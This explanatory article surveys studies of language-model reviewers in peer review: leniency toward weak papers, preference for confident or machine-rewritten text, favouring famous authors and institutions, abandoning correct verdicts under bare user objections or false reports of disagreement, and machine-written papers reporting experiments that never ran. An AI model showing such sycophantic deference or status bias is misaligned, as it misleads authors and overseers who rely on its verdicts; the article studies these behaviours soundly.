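Conference reviewers are usually people, but they may use a language model to review a paper whose authors also used one. If models prefer text like their own, as some model judges do when they compare single answers, these reviews could be too favourable, putting authors who wrote everything themselves at a disadvantage.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, tested whether model-assisted reviewers favour model-assisted papers, using more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from the machine-learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They concluded that model-assisted reviews are more lenient toward weak papers, whether or not those papers were model-assisted. Their first results seemed to show clear favouritism, but most of the effect disappeared when they compared reviews of the same paper.

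### The pattern in the scores

Nobody recorded which authors and reviewers had used a model, so Sharma and colleagues estimated it from vocabulary. Their method treats each text as a mixture in which a share α comes from a model, and finds the α that maximises

Σ log((1 − α) · P(xᵢ) + α · Q(xᵢ)),

where xᵢ is the i-th sentence, and P and Q are its probabilities in human and model writing. They called a text model-assisted if α was above 0.15, and human otherwise.

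The labels are based on wording, which is an imperfect guide to who did the thinking. A reviewer who took a verdict from a chatbot and wrote it up in their own words would count as human, while one who only had a chatbot polish their English might count as assisted. The word frequencies for model writing came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the method may also miss text by Claude or Gemini. Random errors of this kind make a real difference between the groups look smaller by mixing them together.

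The main results come from 74,414 reviews for ICLR 2024 and 2025, with ratings from 1 to 10.

| | Human review | Model-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| Model-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

Model-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and model-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. Model-assisted papers therefore seemed to receive 0.38 points of extra leniency.

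Both kinds of review scored assisted papers below human papers, human reviews by 0.97 points and assisted reviews by 0.59. The difference is again 0.38, which could mean that assisted reviews are kind to assisted papers or that human reviews are harsh on them.

Some research areas might have both more model use and higher ratings, so Sharma and colleagues adjusted for area with a regression:

rating = β₀ + β₁X + β₂T + β₃(X × T) + area effect + error.

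X is 1 for an assisted paper and 0 for a human one, and T is 1 for an assisted review and 0 for a human one. An assisted review adds β₂ to the rating of a human paper and β₂ + β₃ to that of an assisted paper, so the interaction term β₃ is the extra leniency towards assisted papers. Its estimate was 0.376 (95% interval 0.221 to 0.532), so adjusting for area hardly changed the raw gap.

But the regression still compares different papers. Even within one area, the assisted papers that received assisted reviews may have been better than those that received human reviews. Only 685 of the reviews were assisted reviews of assisted papers, so a modest difference in which papers they covered could shift the estimate.

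### Reviews of the same paper

Most ICLR papers have three or four reviews, and 10,945 papers had at least one model-assisted review and one human review. Sharma and colleagues subtracted the average human rating from the average assisted rating for each of these papers, which holds the paper's topic, clarity and quality constant.

The difference averaged 0.244 points for the 10,540 human papers and 0.340 for the 405 assisted ones. The extra leniency towards assisted papers had shrunk from 0.376 to 0.096, with a p-value of 0.058. On ICLR's scale, where the rating above 3 is 5, moving about one review in twenty from a 3 to a 5 would produce a shift of 0.096.

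A p-value of 0.058 is weak evidence of favouritism, particularly because the test was one-tailed, which makes favouritism easier to detect. It is also not evidence that the effect is zero. The gap in the soundness sub-score was 0.080 on a four-point scale, with a p-value of 0.029.

Sharma and colleagues could see only final ratings, because OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviews, overwrites a reviewer's first rating if it changes during discussion with authors and other reviewers. They argue that discussion is unlikely to have created a false effect, citing research showing that 75% to 81% of reviews stay unchanged and that changes tend to bring reviewers closer together. This argument supports the 0.376 more than the 0.096, because discussion may have hidden part of a real gap between two reviews of the same paper.

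### How leniency can look like favouritism

The remaining 0.096 points could arise without favouritism. Sharma and colleagues set aside one random human review of each paper to measure its quality, then compared the other reviews. When the set-aside rating was 3 or lower, assisted reviews scored the paper about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews. The gap was close to zero for better papers. Assisted papers made up 6.2% of this low-rated group but only 2.2% of the papers with a set-aside rating of 8 or more.

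By their counts, about 52% of the assisted papers were in the lowest group, compared with 27.5% of the human papers. Suppose an assisted review adds 0.45 points to every paper in that group, whoever wrote it, and nothing to any other paper. Assisted papers would then gain 0.52 × 0.45 ≈ 0.23 points on average, and human papers 0.275 × 0.45 ≈ 0.12. The gap of about 0.11 is close to the 0.096 that Sharma and colleagues found, even though this rough calculation assumes that reviews treat equally good papers alike. The real pattern must be more complicated, since human papers actually gained 0.244 points, not 0.12.

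This kind of leniency is too small to explain all of the original 0.376. Most of that figure disappeared when the comparison was between reviews of the same paper, so it probably reflected which papers received assisted reviews.

The results for accepted papers, few of which are weak, fit the explanation. When Sharma and colleagues ran the regression on these papers alone, the interaction term fell to 0.134 and was no longer significant (p = 0.30). This is weaker support than it seems, because only 164 of the reviews were assisted reviews of assisted papers. Ratings also help decide which papers are accepted, so excluding rejected papers removes many of the low ratings that the comparison needs.

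General leniency explains the results less well for papers of middling quality. Sharma and colleagues ran a separate regression for each level of quality and found an interaction of about 0.1 for the weakest papers but about 0.5 for those with a set-aside rating of 5 or 6. The interaction was statistically significant only in this middle range. If general leniency were the whole explanation, it should be near zero at every level. Their concluding discussion attributes the overall effect mainly to weak papers, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

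The comparison within papers did not confirm the effect in the middle range. The extra leniency was 0.082 points at a rating of 5 and −0.090 at a rating of 6, neither distinguishable from zero. This comparison is the better test, but it included only 66 assisted papers at one rating and 65 at the other, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Many of these papers are close to the acceptance threshold, where a small bias would matter most.

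The other conferences publish few rejected papers, so their data do not settle the question. The interaction was not significant for NeurIPS 2024 or ICML 2025. For NeurIPS 2025 it was 0.183 on a scale from 1 to 6 (p = 0.031), but the comparison within papers gave a less certain estimate of 0.151 (p = 0.096).

### Reviews and decisions by GPT-4o alone

A person who uses a model can still overrule it, so Sharma and colleagues tested what a model would do alone. They had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, write complete reviews of 540 papers from ICLR 2025. They avoided the newer GPT-5 because its training data might have included the real reviews.

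GPT-4o rated nearly every paper 6 or 7, whatever its quality. Its ratings exceeded human ratings by 1.62 points for human-written papers and by 2.25 points for model-assisted papers. The difference between the two was 0.625 points (p = 0.002), far larger than in real model-assisted reviews.

Compression alone can produce a gap like this. Using the ICLR averages, a reviewer who gave every paper 6.5 without opening it would score human papers 1.38 points above the human reviews and assisted papers 2.35 points above them. The 0.97-point difference would look like favour towards assisted papers, but it would come entirely from their lower human ratings. Comparing reviews of the same paper does not prevent this error. Among accepted papers, GPT-4o was no more lenient towards assisted papers than human ones (−0.04 points), which points to compression rather than a preference for model-written text.

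The real assisted reviews separated good papers from bad much better than GPT-4o did alone. The reviewers may have lowered the model's ratings, asked it to be critical, or used it only to expand on their own objections. Some leniency remained, however. Sharma and colleagues found that the rating agreed with the final accept-or-reject decision in 73.8% of assisted reviews, compared with 77.7% of human ones. Among papers with a set-aside rating of 5, nearly 92% of the assisted reviews that disagreed with the decision had favoured a paper that ICLR rejected.

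Area chairs were also more lenient when they used a model to help summarise the reviews. Sharma and colleagues found that, among papers with the same average rating, spread of ratings and research area, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher if the summary was model-assisted (a coefficient of 0.214 in a logistic regression, and e^0.214 ≈ 1.24). For a paper that otherwise had a 50% chance of acceptance, this would mean a chance of about 55%.

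GPT-4o was much harsher when it made the decision alone. Given only the reviews of 230 papers, it accepted 44, or 19.1%, while the chairs had accepted 46.5%. The chairs had also accepted all 44, so the model picked out clear acceptances and turned down the borderline papers. It may have taken the rating scale literally. The scale labels an 8 as "accept", but reviewers give an 8 only to papers they consider very good.

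The chairs who used a model were evidently not just adopting decisions like GPT-4o's. Sharma and colleagues suggest that chairs may use models mostly to write up acceptances, which need less argument than rejections, or that lenient chairs may use models more. In either case, the model would not have caused the more lenient decisions. The same doubt applies to reviewers, since those who use a model may be more lenient to begin with.

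### Simulated reviewers and machine-written papers

Stronger evidence of favouritism comes from a simulation in which models wrote whole papers and then reviewed them. *LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) took 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR and had DeepSeek models write 100 more from the same keywords. DeepSeek-R1 then played all the reviewers, the authors replying to them, and the area chair. A paper needed an average of 6 across seven ratings to be accepted.

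| | Machine-written papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 6.21 | 5.94 |
| Share of pairs won (8% were ties) | 66% | 26% |
| Accepted | 78% | 49% |

The difference in average score was less than a third of a point, but it had a large effect on acceptance because so many papers scored close to 6. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite review papers on three of the ten topics, and both models gave the machine-written papers higher average scores. DeepSeek-R1's scores therefore cannot be due only to a preference for writing by models in its own family.

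To test whether the machine-written papers were simply better, Li and colleagues asked people to compare the 15 pairs in which the machine-written paper had the largest lead. Two annotators read each pair without knowing which paper was which. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of their judgments and the machine-written one in 33.3%.

This shows that the annotators did not share the model's strong preference, but it is weak evidence that the human papers were better. The percentages represent 17 judgments against 10, with three ties, a split that could easily arise by chance. Six of the 13 annotators had never reviewed a paper, and three were co-authors of the study. Choosing the pairs with the largest leads also selects the cases where the model is most likely to have overrated a paper. However, Li and colleagues removed the figures and appendices from the human papers to disguise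 them, which probably made those papers look worse.

A more basic problem is that the machine-written papers reported experiments that never took place. Running real experiments would have taken too long, so the system predicted plausible results instead. This made the papers worthless as research, but neither DeepSeek-R1 nor the annotators could have learned that from the text, so the comparison measures how convincing the papers were. Real authors who use a model often have real results and may have to report disappointing ones.

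Li and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of style by having a model rephrase human-written papers while keeping their content. With 40% of the text rephrased, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that more recent reviewing models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also gave higher scores to papers that a model had rewritten. Style can therefore raise the score a model gives. The ICLR data neither confirm nor rule out this effect, because a person chose the final rating there.

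Model reviewers do not always prefer AI-generated papers. *AiraXiv* (2026) describes a publishing platform that takes papers from both people and AI systems and reviews them with models. The AI-generated papers received lower average scores than the human ones, among both accepted and rejected papers. Unlike the papers in the simulation, these were not paired by topic, so the AI-generated papers may have scored lower because they were weaker.

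### Later conferences and newer models

Discussion can bring reviewers' final scores closer together. The ICLR 2026 ratings avoid this problem because ICLR reset every rating to its value before the discussion, after a leak of reviewers' identities led to threats and pressure to change ratings.

Both conditions for the illusion were present that year. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, analysed the submissions and reviews with software from Pangram, which sells AI detection. Papers with more AI text received lower scores, and reviews with more AI text gave higher ones. Emi contrasts the first result with the finding that models prefer their own output. But people wrote or edited many of the reviews, so these papers' low average scores are weak evidence of what models prefer. Emi did not report what scores AI-written reviews gave AI-written papers.

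ICML 2026 came closer to testing whether using a model makes a reviewer lenient. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) set out two policies, one that banned models and one that let reviewers use them for purposes such as understanding the paper. Sharma and colleagues warned that a policy of this kind could let in more weak, model-assisted papers. The organisers assigned some reviewers to a policy at random, and 940 papers had reviews from both randomised groups. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), the assigned policy had little effect on scores, confidence or review quality.

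That result suggests that permission to use a model does not by itself make reviewers more generous. It cannot show the effect of using a model, because reviewers with permission did not have to use one. It also does not show whether model-assisted papers fared differently from papers written without a model under the two policies.

In the newest study, *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 submissions to ICLR 2027 and changed only the statement of how the authors had used AI. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, reviewed the versions. Because the rest of each paper stayed the same, differences in quality could not distort the comparison, but the study also could not detect a preference for machine-written style.

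Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any model's ratings. Every model gave lower ratings on average when the statement said that AI had done all the work than when it said the authors had used no AI. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Jev also gave significantly lower ratings when the statement said that an AI agent had run the experiments and drafted the paper while the authors checked each step.

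## Deference to confidence, status and pushback

Besides what they disclose about their use of AI, authors can influence reviewers by how confident they sound, how well known they are and how firmly they answer criticism. Deference is a change of verdict caused by any of these three rather than by new evidence.

Suppose a reviewing model rates a paper 2 out of 4 because its main theorem assumes, without proof, that a certain quantity stays bounded. If the author replies with a half-page proof of this, and the model checks the proof and raises the rating to 3, it has properly changed its mind. If the author instead replies only that the theorem is plainly correct and the reviewer should read it again, a model that still raises the rating to 3 is deferring, even if the theorem turns out to be true.

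Bayes' rule makes the difference exact. If a reviewer starts with some odds that the theorem is sound, a reply should change them to

new odds = old odds × P(reply | sound) / P(reply | flawed),

where the two probabilities are how often authors would send that reply if the theorem were sound and if it were flawed. Say the reviewer starts at odds of 1 to 3, or 25%. If authors of sound theorems can produce a checkable proof 20 times as often as authors of flawed ones, the odds become 20 to 3, or 87%. But authors tend to insist that they are right in either case. If the ratio for insistence is 1.2, the odds become 1.2 to 3, or 29%, and any larger movement is deference. A reviewer that ignored the proof would be making the opposite mistake, so steadiness alone is not a virtue.

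Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the person it is answering, is one possible cause of deference. It best fits deference to pushback, where the author talks to the model directly. When a model only reads a paper that sounds confident or has a famous name on it, it is usually answering someone other than the author.

### Confident and hedged versions of the same paper

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reward a confident tone. Claude Opus 5 wrote two versions of each of 504 anonymised submissions to ICLR 2026, half of which had been accepted. One version had a confident tone, and the other used many hedges, such as "appears" and "tends to". Claude was instructed to keep the claims, evidence and results the same. Six models then reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10, with 4.5 as the line for acceptance.

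| Reviewing model | Mean score, confident / hedged | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Only confident version accepted | Only hedged version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 / 3.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 / 4.2 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.7 / 4.5 | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.2 / 6.7 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
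| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.0 / 7.7 | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.1 / 5.3 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six models preferred the confident version, and none of the differences is likely to be due to chance. The effect on decisions depended on where a model's scores usually fell. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average scores are close to the acceptance threshold, so a 0.4-point drop for hedging moved many papers from accept to reject. Gemma and Qwen also marked hedged papers down, but they scored nearly everything so high that the papers were still accepted.

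Gemini's figures mostly reflect its inconsistency. When it reviewed the same paper repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, compared with about 0.5 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Many papers would therefore have crossed the threshold in one direction or the other regardless of tone, and the net gain for confident versions was only five percentage points.

The experiment shows a penalty for hedging more clearly than a reward for confidence. The hedged versions had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also tested three of the models on papers with one feature changed at a time. Adding hedges to confident papers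 lowered the scores from all three, but removing emphatic words had a clear effect only on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A reviewer could reasonably score a hedged paper lower, because saying a method "may improve" accuracy is a weaker claim than saying it "improves" accuracy. An automatic measure of factual consistency gave the hedged versions 0.895 out of 1 and the confident ones 0.965. Removing the hedges and emphatic words raised the hedged versions' score only to 0.935, so a little content may have changed too. But each paper's results were the same in both versions, so a reviewer who judged the claims by those results would have had little reason to prefer either version.

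A model can judge papers well overall and still prefer confident ones. On the original papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human scores slightly better than human reviewers agreed with one another (0.882 against 0.835 on the measure in *Style over Substance?*), yet no other model favoured confident papers by a larger ratio. Guo, by contrast, found that deleting stated limitations barely changed the scores. Models may mark down a paper that sounds unsure throughout but accept a single paragraph that admits a weakness. Guo used other models, so the comparison is loose.

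Native or non-native style mattered much less. Claude Opus 5 also rewrote the papers in two versions, one with vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of native writers of English and one with those typical of non-native writers. No model showed a significant preference, and mean scores differed by at most about a tenth of a point. To check that the test could detect a bias, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three of the models to give substantial weight to linguistic style, and those models then clearly preferred the native versions. But both versions were grammatical and fit for publication, so the result may not apply to papers with errors in their English.

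### Names, institutions and track records

A well-known author's name can raise a paper's score more than meeting a better journal's standards does. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) made 27 versions of each of 330 economics papers from 110 journals: one anonymous, twenty with different authors' names and six with different universities. Four models rated how suitable each version was for a leading journal, on a scale from 1 to 6.

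GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher under the names of top male economists than without a name. That gap was larger than the one between its ratings of papers from journals ranked 1st to 25th and those ranked 51st to 75th. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 also rated papers higher under famous names, but Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. Famous women's names raised ratings less than famous men's. Invented names made no significant difference, so the benefit came from fame rather than from having a name.

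All four models, including Claude, gave higher ratings when the authors were at MIT or Harvard. Gemma also gave lower ratings when the authors were at universities in Singapore, Thailand and South Africa. The models had the full text and could have judged the paper itself, even if economists at MIT write better papers on average.

Status has similar effects on reviews of machine-learning papers. For *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 submissions to ICLR 2025 under invented author profiles. For accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the higher rating to the version from a highly ranked university in 25.2% of comparisons and to the version from a lower-ranked one in 7.4%, with the rest tied. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 15.3% and 6.2%. Some reviews openly cited the affiliation, as in "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good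 sign."

The publication record mattered more. Authors with 100 papers at leading venues scored higher than authors with none in roughly 20% to 50% of comparisons, depending on the model, and rarely scored lower. Most models also favoured a senior researcher over an undergraduate.

Llama 3.1 70B's printed ratings were tied in 97% of the university comparisons for accepted papers, but its underlying probabilities more often favoured the highly ranked university. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used the probability the model gave to every possible rating to calculate the expected rating, Σ r · P(r). Suppose a model gives a 6 a probability of 60% and a 7 a probability of 40% for one university, and 55% and 45% for another. It prints a 6 both times, but the expected ratings are 6.40 and 6.45. By this measure, Llama favoured the highly ranked university in 57% of comparisons and the other in 28%.

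*Justice in Judgment* suggests that training may have hidden the model's preference without removing it. Rounding is a simpler explanation, since printing whole numbers hides small differences. The percentages also show how often one version won, not by how much, so a large share of wins may reflect a very small advantage.

Human reviewers defer to status too. At WSDM 2017, a conference on web search, the organisers let some reviewers see the authors' names and hid them from others. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) estimates that seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63 for papers by famous authors, 1.58 for those from top universities and 2.10 for those from top companies. These increases would raise a 50% chance of a positive recommendation to about 62%, 61% and 68% respectively.

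Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an even larger effect in human reviewers, from a 2022 experiment in which Huber and colleagues invited 3,300 people to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. When reviewers saw only the laureate's name, 22.6% recommended rejection, compared with 48.2% when they saw no name and 65.4% when they saw only the other author's. The comparison with the models is rough because Huber and colleagues used one unpublished paper, while the models rated hundreds of published ones.

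### Who wrote the code

Code either has a given security flaw or does not, so researchers can check whether an author's status changes how many flaws a model finds. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 faulty C or C++ functions and their corrected versions. They attributed each function either to a principal security engineer with a distinguished past or to a newly hired junior developer. The table shows how the results changed, in percentage points, when the code was attributed to the junior developer.

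| Model | Change in share of flaws found | Change in share of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 | +23.5 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | +17.6 | +18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | +3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 | −5.8 |

The code author's job title changed how readily models reported a flaw, but did not make them better at recognising one. When code was attributed to a junior, Mistral and Llama flagged more of the faulty functions, but also flagged about as many additional correct ones. Precision stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 across all the models and both kinds of author description in the study, and flagging functions at random would give 0.50. For Mistral, three-quarters of the gap between how often it flagged the junior's code and the senior engineer's came from leniency towards the senior, and a quarter from strictness towards the junior.

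GPT-5.2 found slightly more flaws in the senior engineer's code, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no significant difference. But Claude found 28 percentage points fewer of the flaws when told that an automated check had marked the code safe than when told that the check had marked it vulnerable. An earlier check is better evidence than a job title, so some of this difference may be reasonable. However, Claude's false alarm rate was also 32 points lower, so the information did not help it tell safe code from vulnerable code.

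Tests of whether what authors write about their own code affects models' reviews of it have had mixed results. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites one test in which the description of a change led reviewing models to miss real vulnerabilities, and another in which comments in the code had no significant effect on leading models.

### Objections without new evidence

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, separated the effect of an argument from the effect of a person objecting. They had eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, answer multiple-choice questions, and paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model. They presented the conflicting answer either as a user's objection in the same conversation or side by side with the original, as a judge would see it. About half of the original answers were correct, and when the original was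 wrong, the conflicting answer was always right.

| How the other answer arrived | Model adopted it | When its own answer was right | When its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, both with reasoning | 44% | 31% | 56% |
| As an objection with full reasoning | 56% | 45% | 66% |
| As an objection with only an answer, and a request to assess it | 24% | 16% | 32% |
| As a flat statement of what the answer should be | 85% | 76% | 93% |

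The first two rows contain the same arguments. Presenting them as a user's objection made the models abandon a right answer 45% of the time instead of 31%, although GPT-4o mini showed the opposite effect. In the last row, a bare statement with no reasons was more persuasive than a full argument. Tone may not fully explain this, because the other two kinds of objection included an instruction to weigh the new material against the earlier analysis. The bare statement did not, so the models may have treated it as a correction to carry out.

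In every row, the models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, so the objections improved accuracy overall. This depended on the models being wrong half the time. If a judge is right in a fraction p of cases and receives the same kind of objection every time, its accuracy afterwards is

p(1 − F_c) + (1 − p)F_i,

where F_c and F_i are the rates at which it gives up correct and incorrect verdicts. With the rates for flat statements, a judge that starts at 50% rises to 59%, but one that starts at 80% falls to 38%. Seeing the answers side by side would leave the better judge at 66%. The more accurate a judge is, the more it has to lose by being agreeable.

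*Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, tested nine newer models that were already acting as judges. The models decided, for example, whether text was safe, toxic or machine-written. After each verdict, the researchers objected with mild doubt, a counterargument, a claim of expertise or a false report that other reviewers disagreed, and repeated the objection for ten turns. False reports of disagreement changed between 19% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the task. Trivial edits to the prompt, without any objection, changed only 2% to 9%. Another model that argued against the verdict and adapted to the judge's replies changed between 62% and 91% of verdicts.

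Where the right answer was known, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted objections moved away from it, as did 70% of the changes when another model argued. The researchers had chosen borderline items, which raised the share of verdicts that changed. On an ordinary sample for one task, the share changed by scripted objections was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the share changed by the other model's arguments was about the same.

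Across all kinds of pressure, Grok 4.1 with reasoning kept an average of 81% of its verdicts, Gemini 3 Flash 80% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 51%, and GPT-5 kept 42%. The three steadiest judges were the only ones run with reasoning on, and Grok 4.1 kept only 65% without it, so the ranking may reflect that setting more than differences between the companies.

### Who objects, and in which direction

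None of the models in *Jagged Judges* is current. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested later models, including GPT-6 and Claude 5.5, and varied who objected. Each model played a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated how much a client should set aside for items such as unpaid debts. The client's management had recorded a low figure, and the audit team expected a higher one. Someone then told the model, without giving a reason, that its estimate was too high or too low.

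Each model judged every case both with three documents supporting management's figure and with only management's explanation, so the experiment also measured how the models respond to real evidence. The table gives the effects of evidence and of pushback as percentages of the gap between management's figure and the audit team's. The second column is the average movement after an unsupported objection from the partner in charge, beyond any movement after a neutral request to confirm the estimate.

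| Model | Effect of three documents | Effect of the partner's objection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 44 | 24 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 25 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 58 | 67 |

GPT-6 Astra came close to the ideal of changing its assessment in response to evidence but not opinion. Its small shift in response to the partner was not distinguishable from zero. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemma 4 shifted more in response to an unsupported opinion than to documents.

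The client's finance chief had much less influence. When he called the estimate too high, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never lowered it, while Haiku did so in about a third of trials. To test whether the models were deferring to colleagues and resisting outsiders, Wang added a reviewer from another audit firm, who had no stake in the result. This reviewer moved the estimates about as much as a colleague of equal rank did, and sometimes more. The models seemed to respond to whether the objector stood to gain.

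The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 changed their estimates almost only when the objector wanted a more cautious one, whereas Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Gemma 4 changed theirs in both directions. Wang's cases have no correct estimate, so they measure changes in the estimates, not errors, and each model faced only one objection at a time. A partner's opinion also deserves some weight in a real firm, where partners supervise the work.

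Human reviewers change their scores less often, and sometimes for better reasons. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) reports that the overall score changed in 29.7% of the human reviews in its data after the authors replied, usually by half a point. Authors' replies often contain new results, so many of these changes may be justified. But in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), some of the best predictors of a change were factors the authors could hardly affect, including the reviewer's first score and the other reviewers' average score.

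### Whether training on approval is the cause

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people trained the models to be agreeable without meaning to. Developers show people pairs of replies, record which one they prefer, and train the model to write more replies of that kind. Suppose that the training reward is

r = q + c · a,

where q is the quality of a reply, a is 1 if the reply agrees with the user and 0 if it does not, and c is how much the raters like agreement for its own sake. A model that maximises r will contradict a user only when doing so improves the reply by more than c. If the user is an author defending a paper, the model will let small faults go.

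Some evidence supports this account. According to Wang, earlier research found that the human preferences behind this training reward agreement with the user, and that the training makes models give in more under repeated pushback. Larger models and models trained to reason give in less. Kim and Khashabi's results also fit, since models accepted the same argument more often when it came from a user whom they may have learned to please.

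This account explains only part of the behavior, however. In their side-by-side test, with no user objecting, the models still abandoned a right answer 31% of the time, presumably because they could not tell which argument was better. The conversation added only 14 percentage points, bringing the rate to 45%. The models' ability to judge and their willingness to please both contribute, as they do to self-preference.

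Wang's results are harder to explain as approval-seeking. Every model moved less on average for the client's finance chief than for the partner, and the GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 moved almost only towards the safer estimate. Simple approval-seeking would have led the models to yield as readily to the client as to the partner, and in either direction. When the partner hinted at a promotion or the finance chief hinted at a job, the models moved less than without the hint. They often called the job offer a threat to their independence. Training that encourages caution could explain why some models moved almost only towards the safer estimate, but Wang did not test any cause.

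Imitation is a simpler explanation than training for approval for why models defer to confident prose and famous names, because models learn from human writing and human reviewers also favour famous authors. Neither explanation predicts that GPT-5.2 would find more flaws in a senior engineer's code. A better test would compare the same reviewing model before and after approval training, which none of these experiments did.

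### Hiding names, fixing verdicts and asking for evidence

Hiding the authors' identity is the simplest remedy, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues recommend it to editors. A model cannot favour a paper for coming from MIT if it does not know where the paper came from, but it may still recognise a public paper, as some Claude versions did in Guo's tests. Hiding names also does not stop models from favouring confident writing. The papers in *Style over Substance?* were already anonymous, and rewording the reviewing models' instructions did not remove this preference. Guo put critiques into neutral language before having a model rate them. A conference could try the same with papers, but the rewording might alter their claims.

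Making the verdict final before the author replies would stop authors from changing it by insisting, but it would also exclude any new proof they offer. Kim and Khashabi's results point to a compromise. The reviewer records its first verdict, then a new session of the model, without the earlier conversation, compares the criticism and the author's reply side by side. In their tests, the side-by-side format gave the largest net gain in accuracy of any format, but the models still chose the wrong answer in 31% of the cases where their own answer had been right.

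The record of a review needs to include both the first verdict and the objection, because someone who read only the final explanation would mistake deference for independent analysis. In Wang's experiment, models that changed their estimates usually rederived the new figure from the case materials, and only a minority of their explanations mentioned the person who had objected.

Wang also proposes telling the model to treat an objection without evidence as a request for evidence, not a reason to revise. The proposal is untested, but the results in Kim and Khashabi's table suggest it might help. When the prompt asked the models to assess a bare answer, they gave up their own correct answers 16% of the time, compared with 76% for the flat statement.

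In the same table, the rate rose from 16% to 45% when the objection came with full reasoning, although in those cases the reasoning led to a wrong answer. Requiring authors to give reasons would therefore stop one who only insists, but not one with a plausible bad argument. The rule has to require something the reviewer can check, such as a proof, a rerun experiment or a document, and the reviewer has to check it. Training a model never to yield would not solve this, as Wang notes, because it can make the model ignore good evidence.

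Disagreement among several judges can help predict which verdicts will change after an objection. In *Jagged Judges*, the more evenly the nine models split before anyone objected, the more often their verdicts changed later, with an average correlation of about 0.6. A conference could send closely split cases to a person before the author replies.

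## Effects of order and chance on a verdict

A judge's verdict can also change when nobody has objected to it and the work is the same. Sometimes swapping two answers in the prompt is enough. A change caused only by the order of the items is called a position effect. Running the same prompt again can also change the verdict, because a language model usually picks each token at random from the likely ones, and a different pick early in a review can lead to a different score.

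### The swap test

Researchers test for position effects by having a judge compare answers A and B twice, once with each answer first, and counting how often the preferred answer changes. If they used only one order, they could not tell whether the judge preferred an answer or its position. Suppose three judges compare chatbots X and Y on 100 questions in both orders and never declare a tie.

| Invented judge | X's wins when X is first | X's wins when X is second | Preference for X | Lean toward first place |
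|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 70 | 70 | 20 points | 0 |
| First-place | 70 | 30 | 0 | 20 points |
| Mixed | 80 | 50 | 15 points | 15 points |

If X always came first, Steady and First-place would look identical, with 70 wins for X. The swap shows that First-place has no preference between the chatbots at all. If p₁ is X's share of wins in first place and p₂ its share in second place,

preference for X = (p₁ + p₂)/2 − ½,

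lean toward first place = (p₁ − p₂)/2.

The lean is a net figure, so reversals in opposite directions cancel out. A judge might pick whichever answer is shown first in both orders on 15 pairs, and whichever is shown second in both orders on another 15. Its lean would be zero even though it reversed its verdict on 30 pairs.

### GPT-4 and ChatGPT as judges in 2023

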